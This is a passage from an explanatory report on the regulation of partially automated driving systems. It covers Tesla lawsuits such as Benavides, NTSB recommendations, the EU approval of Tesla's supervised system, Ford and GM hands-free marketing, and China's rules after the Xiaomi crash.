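Tesla customers have also sued the company in federal court in California, and in August 2025 a judge let some of them sue together as a class. The judge reasoned in part that Tesla's website was buyers' main source of information, so almost everyone who paid thousands of dollars for the software would have read the description there (quoted in Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

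The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and threw out the order allowing the class actions on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The plaintiffs had relied on a statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court ruled against them because they hadn't proved that all of them had seen it. The drivers have asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

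The ruling doesn't mean that Tesla's statements were true. The DMV only had to show that an advertisement was misleading, whereas a class of buyers has to show that its members saw the same statement. Without a class, most of these legal claims will probably be abandoned, because the price of a software package is rarely worth an individual lawsuit.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in a Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla has always said that McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

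Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla separately. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let them argue that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. McGee had admitted to driving unsafely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) adds in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

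In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, which implies the jury valued the losses at roughly $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total Tesla owed to $243 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

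Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, grant a new trial or cut the award. It argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash, that the car wasn't defective, and that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements about Autopilot. Tesla also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages against it, which would reduce the total to about $169 million. It said the Constitution sets a lower limit in this case, allowing punitive damages no greater than those compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

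Bloom refused in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, Reuters reports. Tesla's case is before a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to Kuai Keji (2026), a Chinese technology site.

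The misrepresentation claim never reached the jury, which could have found Tesla partly responsible because Autopilot worked on a road it wasn't designed for or because its warnings were poor. Musk's statements were part of the evidence, but only the jurors can know how much they counted. Electrek therefore goes too far in treating the verdict as proof that Tesla misled drivers.

### Other verdicts and settlements

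Benavides is unusual because lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement (Fortune, 2025), and Tesla has won before juries. In 2023, it won two Autopilot trials in California, one brought by a Los Angeles driver whose car had hit a kerb and one over a crash that killed a driver, Micah Lee. In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the widow of the driver killed in Delray Beach seek punitive damages. Tesla relied heavily on that decision when it challenged the Benavides verdict.

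Between that verdict and February 2026, Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot crash lawsuits without disclosing what it paid, Electrek reports. It settled another in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

The September case would have tested the effect of advertising more directly than Benavides did. In February 2023, Genesis Mendoza's Model S hit a fire engine blocking a lane of a Californian motorway. Mendoza died and his brother was seriously injured. Their family's lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements had misled buyers about what the car could do. According to ITHome (2026), another Chinese technology site, Judge Vince Chhabria called the name misleading and allowed a fraud claim based on Musk's statements to go ahead. A jury would then have had to consider whether Mendoza believed those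 statements and drove differently because of them, but the case settled first.

### How Ford and GM advertise hands-free driving

Ford and GM market their systems as hands-free. Ford promotes the share of highways that BlueCruise covers, and GM promotes the number of miles mapped for Super Cruise. Both names build on cruise control, which most drivers already know they have to supervise, although neither name includes a word like "assist".

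"Hands-free" is a safer claim than "Full Self-Driving" because it is literally true on the roads the companies have approved, but it can still mislead by omission. The cruise control in the 2022 Mach-E was designed not to brake for a vehicle stopped in its lane when the car was traveling above about 65 mph. A driver who hears that Ford has approved a highway for hands-free driving at up to 80 mph may reasonably assume that the car will brake. GM's use of "eyes-off" for the system it plans for 2028 is helpful because it at least implies that today's drivers have to keep watching the road.

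Neither company appears to have faced a case like California's. Such a case would be harder to bring, because the regulator would have to show that a true statement left a false impression.

### Are manuals and on-screen warnings enough?

Tesla argued in Benavides that it had no duty to warn McGee, that it had given extensive warnings anyway, and that better warnings wouldn't have prevented the crash. The last argument is a serious one, because a driver who ignores a message on the screen may well ignore a blunter one. Searching the floor for a phone at 62 mph is obviously dangerous, and McGee conceded that he wasn't driving safely.

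But McGee's testimony shows why warnings about the driver's duty can fail. He knew he was supposed to be watching but took the risk because he thought the car would stop. A warning to pay attention does little to correct drivers' mistaken beliefs about what happens if they don't. To correct those beliefs, the manufacturer has to tell drivers plainly what the car will fail to do. Ford's manual for the Mach-E left out a limit of this kind.

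Drivers also learn from using the car, and after months of uneventful trips they can easily dismiss a warning that never seems to come true. A name such as "Autopilot" reinforces what they have learned because it fits their experience better than the manual does. Changing the name would remove that reinforcement, but drivers would still learn from uneventful trips.

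## Would rules set in advance work better than defect investigations?

Rules set in advance would probably work better for the parts of these systems that engineers can test before a car goes on sale, such as how they check the driver's attention. They couldn't replace defect investigations, because no test programme catches every failure and a new standard usually covers only new cars. No study appears to have compared the two approaches directly. The closest thing to a trial is in Europe, where authorities have spent most of 2026 deciding whether to allow a version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla already sells in the United States without needing approval.

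### What the NTSB has asked for since 2017

The NTSB began asking for federal requirements after the Williston crash. In April 2026 the NTSB wrote to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford with six new recommendations, and closed five old ones that the government had not carried out:

| Year | Sent to | Request | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand automated control in a crash | Closed, unacceptable action |
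| 2017 | NHTSA | Use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles | Closed, unacceptable action |
| 2017 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require makers to report incidents, crashes and mileage | Closed, unacceptable action |
| 2020 | NHTSA | Develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International | Closed, acceptable action |
| 2020 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to meet those standards | Closed, acceptable action |
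| 2026 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for makers of Level 2 systems | New |
| 2026 | NHTSA | Require telematics that alert the maker to reportable crashes | New |
| 2026 | NHTSA | Require crash recorders to store Level 2 data | New |
| 2026 | NHTSA | Require effective driver monitoring in new Level 2 cars | New |
| 2026 | Ford | Improve driver monitoring in new vehicles | New |
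| 2026 | Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding | New |

The 2020 requests are marked "acceptable action", which is odd because no standard for driver monitoring exists. The board replaced both with a single, more specific request. In 2020 it wanted NHTSA to develop a standard with SAE International and then require it. Now it lists three things a monitoring system must do: warn the driver when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and repeat alerts soon enough to keep the driver from looking away for long. The 2022 Mach-E failed to do the first in San Antonio and probably the second in Philadelphia. NHTSA would still have to set the limits, such as how many seconds of glances are too many.

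On the driving itself, the board wants only guidelines from the Department of Transportation, covering the maximum speed for these systems and which safety functions must be on while they are in use. Manufacturers could ignore guidelines, but the department could publish them much sooner than a binding standard, and NHTSA could cite them in a defect case against a company that ignored them.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, went further than the recommendations. She said that in a perfect world the regulator would set minimum standards for safety technologies, test and rate them, and put the results on the car's window sticker. She pointed out that a car can currently earn five stars in the federal ratings without any collision-prevention technology.

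The board wanted replies within 90 days, but NHTSA does not appear to have committed itself to any of its three recommendations.

### What is on the way in Washington

NHTSA has announced no plan that would close the gap. Its emergency-braking standard covers one function that these systems rely on, and its planned crash-reporting rule would help it learn of failures but would not prevent them. In September 2025 it announced three rulemakings on automated vehicles, but they concern vehicles built without manual controls, which have no driver to supervise them.

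In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress ordered research into driver monitoring as a way to reduce distraction, complacency and foreseeable misuse, but left the Department of Transportation to decide whether a rule was necessary. Senator Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act, introduced in 2025, would require companies to define the conditions in which their automated vehicles can operate safely and prevent them from operating outside those conditions. Congress does not appear to have passed it or any law that sets a performance standard for Level 2 systems.

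### How Europe approves a system before sale

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a car or one of its regulated systems. For Level 2 systems, the main rule is UN Regulation 171, on "driver control assistance systems", which took effect in September 2024. The manufacturer must show that the system works within its stated limits, detects when a driver stops paying attention, and escalates its warnings. The authority examines the company's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must keep reporting on the system after approval.

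The rules are strictest about the driver's hands. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), Europe already allows systems that help with steering while the driver holds the wheel, and hands-free systems on motorways. *Briefing*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, describes a planned revision that would let cars on motorways combine hands-free driving with "system-initiated manoeuvres". These are actions, such as lane changes, that the car starts without the driver's approval.

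Tesla also wanted to offer that combination in towns and on country roads. According to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, this goes beyond even the planned revision.

European law also requires new cars, with or without partial automation, to have a distraction warning. The requirement has applied to newly approved models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. At 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, the car must warn a driver who has been looking down, for example at a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds. That limit is stricter than Ford's in the Mach-E, but like Ford's, it covers only single long looks, so the San Antonio driver's last short glances at his screen before the fatal crash would not have triggered a warning.

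### The exemption that Tesla used

Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law because the existing rules didn't permit what it wanted to sell. Article 39 covers new technology that conflicts with current requirements, and the applicant has to show that the technology is at least as safe as if it met them.

One country's authority assesses the system and can grant a provisional approval, valid in that country. Other countries may recognise it. To authorise approval across the EU, the European Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which represents the member states. At least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

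Tesla applied to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system in April 2026 on the understanding that sensors would check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. The driver doesn't have to hold the wheel. A driver who isn't attentive enough gets a series of signals and can eventually lose access to the system for a time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
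|---|---|
| 10 April | The RDW grants provisional approval in the Netherlands |
| 30 April | The Swedish Transport Administration urges a vote against EU approval unless Tesla removes the system's ability to speed |
| 6 October | Germany's transport ministry backs approval, with a cap on speeding |
| 3 November | The RDW announces that it has approved Tesla's changes, including the cap |
| 11 November | Euronews reports Finland's approval |
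| 25 November | The Commission confirms that the committee meeting planned for 1 December will take place on the 15th |
| 4 December | France announces that it will vote in favour |

As of 5 December, the vote has not taken place. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee had met twice without voting. By then, nearly a dozen countries had individually approved the system, and Italy was the most populous of those that had begun a rollout. France's support matters because most of the others are small and add little toward the 65% threshold. Shortly before France's announcement, Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission still required further safety changes.

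A vote to reject would also invalidate Tesla's national approvals, including the Dutch one, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

### What other countries objected to

The main complaint was that the system the RDW approved let drivers set it to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. On a country road with a limit of 80 km/h (50 mph), the car could drive at 120 km/h (75 mph), which would more than double its kinetic energy in a crash.

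Tesla argued that drivers needed this margin because the system can misread a speed limit and drive too slowly, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic. Misreading is a real problem, but a 50% margin is a crude fix, and drivers could use it just as easily when the car had read the sign correctly. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes the Swedish Transport Administration's warning that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine the law and the expected safety benefits.

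Estonia and Denmark approved the system anyway, reasoning that the driver is responsible for the car's speed. American manufacturers make a similar argument when NHTSA alleges a defect, and it has the same weakness here. Drivers are responsible for obeying the limit, but the authority is deciding whether to allow a feature that makes it easy to speed.

Finland's agency, Traficom, pointed out that a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs an extra step to take over, and may have to grab a wheel that is already turning while still watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel, which could make this harder. Traficom was also worried about slippery roads, and about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. Autopilot is a different system, but its record on slippery roads makes that concern reasonable. Traficom's overall view of Tesla's technology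 was still positive, and it thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver.

In response to the objections, Tesla cut the maximum margin from 50% to 10%, tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. On the same 80 km/h road, the car can now do 88 km/h (55 mph) at most. Sweden had wanted no speeding, but Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that the German ministry accepted 10% because slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes smooth traffic flow.

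This is the best evidence for approval in advance. European authorities obtained stricter limits on speed less than seven months after the Dutch approval, without having to prove a defect or wait for a crash. Tesla had to persuade them because it needed their votes. In the United States, NHTSA has to prove its case if Tesla refuses to make a change, and California spent more than four years getting the company to stop using one product name. But the European authorities did not act entirely in advance, because Dutch owners had been driving with the 50% setting since the spring.

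### What the Dutch tests can show

The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads over 18 months, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The RDW's data experts also checked Tesla's statistical analysis. No American authority does anything comparable before a Level 2 system goes on sale.

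These tests can show whether the car warns a driver who looks away, or how it handles a particular junction, but not how often it crashes. The assessment included data from 1.8 million km (1.1 million miles) of driving with the system in Europe, which is far too little to measure a crash rate.

Tesla tried to avoid this problem by measuring other behaviour. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a study in which the company compared its own professional test drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners driving by hand. The study counted behaviours such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and failure to use the indicators. All seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters said it provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. Hard braking may be linked to danger,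 but a driver who honks less isn't necessarily safer, and professional test drivers would probably do well in any car.

The RDW also became more cautious in its own claims. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was calling the system "at least as safe". The exemption requires only the weaker claim, but the RDW did not say either time that using the system is safer than driving by hand, which is what most buyers will want to know.

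By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) "without any relevant incidents", according to the RDW. At the rates in Tesla's North American data for 2025, drivers using the system would have had about three major collisions over that distance, and drivers steering by hand about six. Having none would be a good result, but the RDW doesn't explain what makes an incident relevant, and it might not count a crash that it blamed on another driver. The distance is also far too short to assess the risk of death, since we would expect only about 0.2 deaths at the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles.

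### How independent is the approval authority?

An authority that works with a company for 18 months may come to see the application as a joint project. Reuters obtained emails in which Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting its methods. RDW staff often replied by stressing "shared" or "mutual" objectives, which made five experts on regulating automated vehicles doubt the authority's impartiality. The RDW said that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and that contact with them is routine.

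Regulators can't avoid some contact with manufacturers, because only the manufacturer can explain how its software is meant to behave. NHTSA relies on Tesla and Ford for this too, but it normally writes to them as an investigator, with the threat of fines, and publishes its questions. Europeans can see much less. The RDW says it can't always release details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed.

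The committee that will decide for the whole EU also meets in private. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC objects that outside experts have no formal way to take part, although the vote will affect far more than Tesla. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which every manufacturer would have the same freedom. In the US, a proposed safety standard normally goes through a public comment period. Europe could publish the test results and invite comments before a vote, and still require approval in advance.

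A careful process also doesn't guarantee that officials ask the right questions. Ford obtained permission for BlueCruise on European motorways through the same exemption route, so a rule requiring approval wouldn't by itself have kept hands-free BlueCruise off the road. ETSC (2024) objected to hands-free exemptions in a letter dated 18 March 2024, 15 days after the Philadelphia crash. Ford's approval doesn't prove that anyone overlooked the problem with stationary vehicles, because the European version may treat them differently from the 2022 American Mach-E.

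### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier near roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to data Xiaomi published, the car had been travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its driver-assistance system on. It warned of an obstacle and the driver took over only seconds before the impact, and the car was still doing about 97 km/h (60 mph) shortly before it hit the barrier. As in several Tesla cases, the warning came so late that requiring the driver to take over did little good.

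The government responded quickly. In April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to stop trying out unfinished software on customers, and to get approval before changing driver assistance by remote update. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2. The draft would require track and road tests, checks on the driver's hands and gaze, and data recording, starting in 2027.

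China went from a fatal crash to a draft standard covering every manufacturer in less than six months. NHTSA took seven and a half years to go from the Williston crash to the Autopilot recall, which covered one manufacturer. But the Chinese rules were as much a reaction to deaths as an American defect case is, and a standard written that fast may contain mistakes that show up only later. The rules have not been in force long enough for anyone to know whether they prevent crashes. They also haven't kept out Tesla's supervised system, which the company began sending to some Chinese customers on 4 December 2026 after long regulatory delays.

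### Does approval in advance delay safer cars?

Manufacturers' strongest argument is that rules set in advance fit the technology that exists when they are written. Traficom explains that Tesla needed some of its European exemptions because the law assumes separate systems for separate functions, whereas Tesla's software works as a single system. Nobody who wrote those rules intended to forbid that design. A standard that specifies results, such as how soon a car must warn a distracted driver, is less likely to have this problem than one that specifies parts.

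Tesla also says that delay leads to deaths, and has encouraged its supporters to press regulators for faster approval. Tesla's North American data suggest that the system cuts major collisions by 49%, or about 0.2 per million miles, though this isn't adjusted for when drivers choose to use it. Dutch owners covered 15 million miles in about the first two months, which is roughly 80 million miles a year. If the 49% reduction is real and applies in the Netherlands, then at that mileage the system would have prevented roughly two dozen collisions serious enough to set off an airbag during the 18 months of testing.

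That would be a real harm, and it would be many times larger across the whole EU. But the estimate assumes a safety benefit that nobody has established. Homendy contrasts partial automation with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which together halved rear-end crashes in an IIHS study. In 2024, IIHS found that partial automation did not lower crash rates and concluded that it was mainly a convenience. If that is also true of Tesla's system, waiting did not make driving less safe. Homendy's own car has lane centring, but she leaves it off because she knows she would get distracted.

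The delay argument is much stronger for a technology with a proven benefit. Even then, rules are not always the quickest way to spread the technology. In 2016, eight years before NHTSA issued its standard, twenty carmakers agreed to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the cars they sold in the United States.

The direct cost of approval is small for a large company. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 from the RDW. Spread over the 40,000 Dutch cars that already had the system in June, that is about €9 each. For a small manufacturer such as VinFast, with 6,314 cars in its American recall, the same bill would come to about €58 a car, not counting its engineers' time. Defect investigations also cost companies money, as when Tesla had to check thousands of records by hand for NHTSA,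 but only if something seems to have gone wrong.

### Does defect work always come too late?

Safety groups object that NHTSA usually starts investigating after people have been hurt. The Autopilot case supports their objection. NHTSA knew in 2017 that drivers could stop paying attention, but the recall came only after many more crashes. A standard that tested whether drivers were looking at the road would have given Tesla a reason to fix the monitoring years earlier, whether or not anyone could prove a defect.

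NHTSA doesn't legally have to wait for injuries, though. The agency opened the VinFast case with no confirmed crash, and Rivian recalled its software after a single crash. Defect investigations can be quick when the fault is a plain malfunction, but they are slow when the car works as designed and the manufacturer disputes that the design is unreasonable. A standard would help most in those slow cases. Suppose federal rules had required cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles at every speed at which BlueCruise was available, or had limited BlueCruise to speeds at which cruise control responded to them. NHTSA would not then have needed nearly two years of engineering analysis to consider whether Ford's cut-off was acceptable.

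Writing such a rule also takes time. The board's 2017 requests on crash data made no progress for almost nine years, and carmakers can get years to comply with a new standard, as they did with emergency braking. An agency that has lost almost a third of its staff can't easily write a complicated standard and run its investigations at the same time.

Manufacturers might also design for the test. The Mach-E did well in emergency-braking tests, but its drivers could use BlueCruise at much higher speeds than those tests covered. A Level 2 standard would need to cover every speed at which drivers can use the system, and NHTSA would have to keep revising it.

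### Software updates and cars already on the road

Approval in advance gives regulators more control over updates. When Tesla wanted to cut its speed margin and change the product's name in Europe, the RDW had to assess and approve the changes. In the United States, Tesla relaxed its rules on phone use in late 2025 by sending out new software, and NHTSA could only ask questions afterwards. Advance approval can also delay a useful correction, so an authority needs a fast route for changes that clearly make a car safer.

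A standard has the advantage of covering every manufacturer from the same date. It would have applied to the 2.4 million Fords that NHTSA left out of the BlueCruise investigation if they had been built after the standard took effect. But a recall is usually the only way to require a repair to cars already on the road.

European authorities can also act after approval. The RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate further or impose measures. But Europe is weaker at finding out why a particular crash happened. ETSC has called for independent investigations with public findings, like the NTSB's. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* relies heavily on NHTSA's two open investigations to argue against recognising the Dutch approval. The RDW replies that American and European software are not directly comparable, which is fair, but without similar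 investigations in Europe, critics have little other evidence.

Europe's rollout may provide better evidence if the authorities publish the data. The RDW already receives monthly data, and European crash recorders should show whether cruise control and automatic steering were on. With mileage by type of road, researchers could check whether crash rates changed after Tesla reduced the speed margin and tightened its monitoring, as regulators had demanded in advance.
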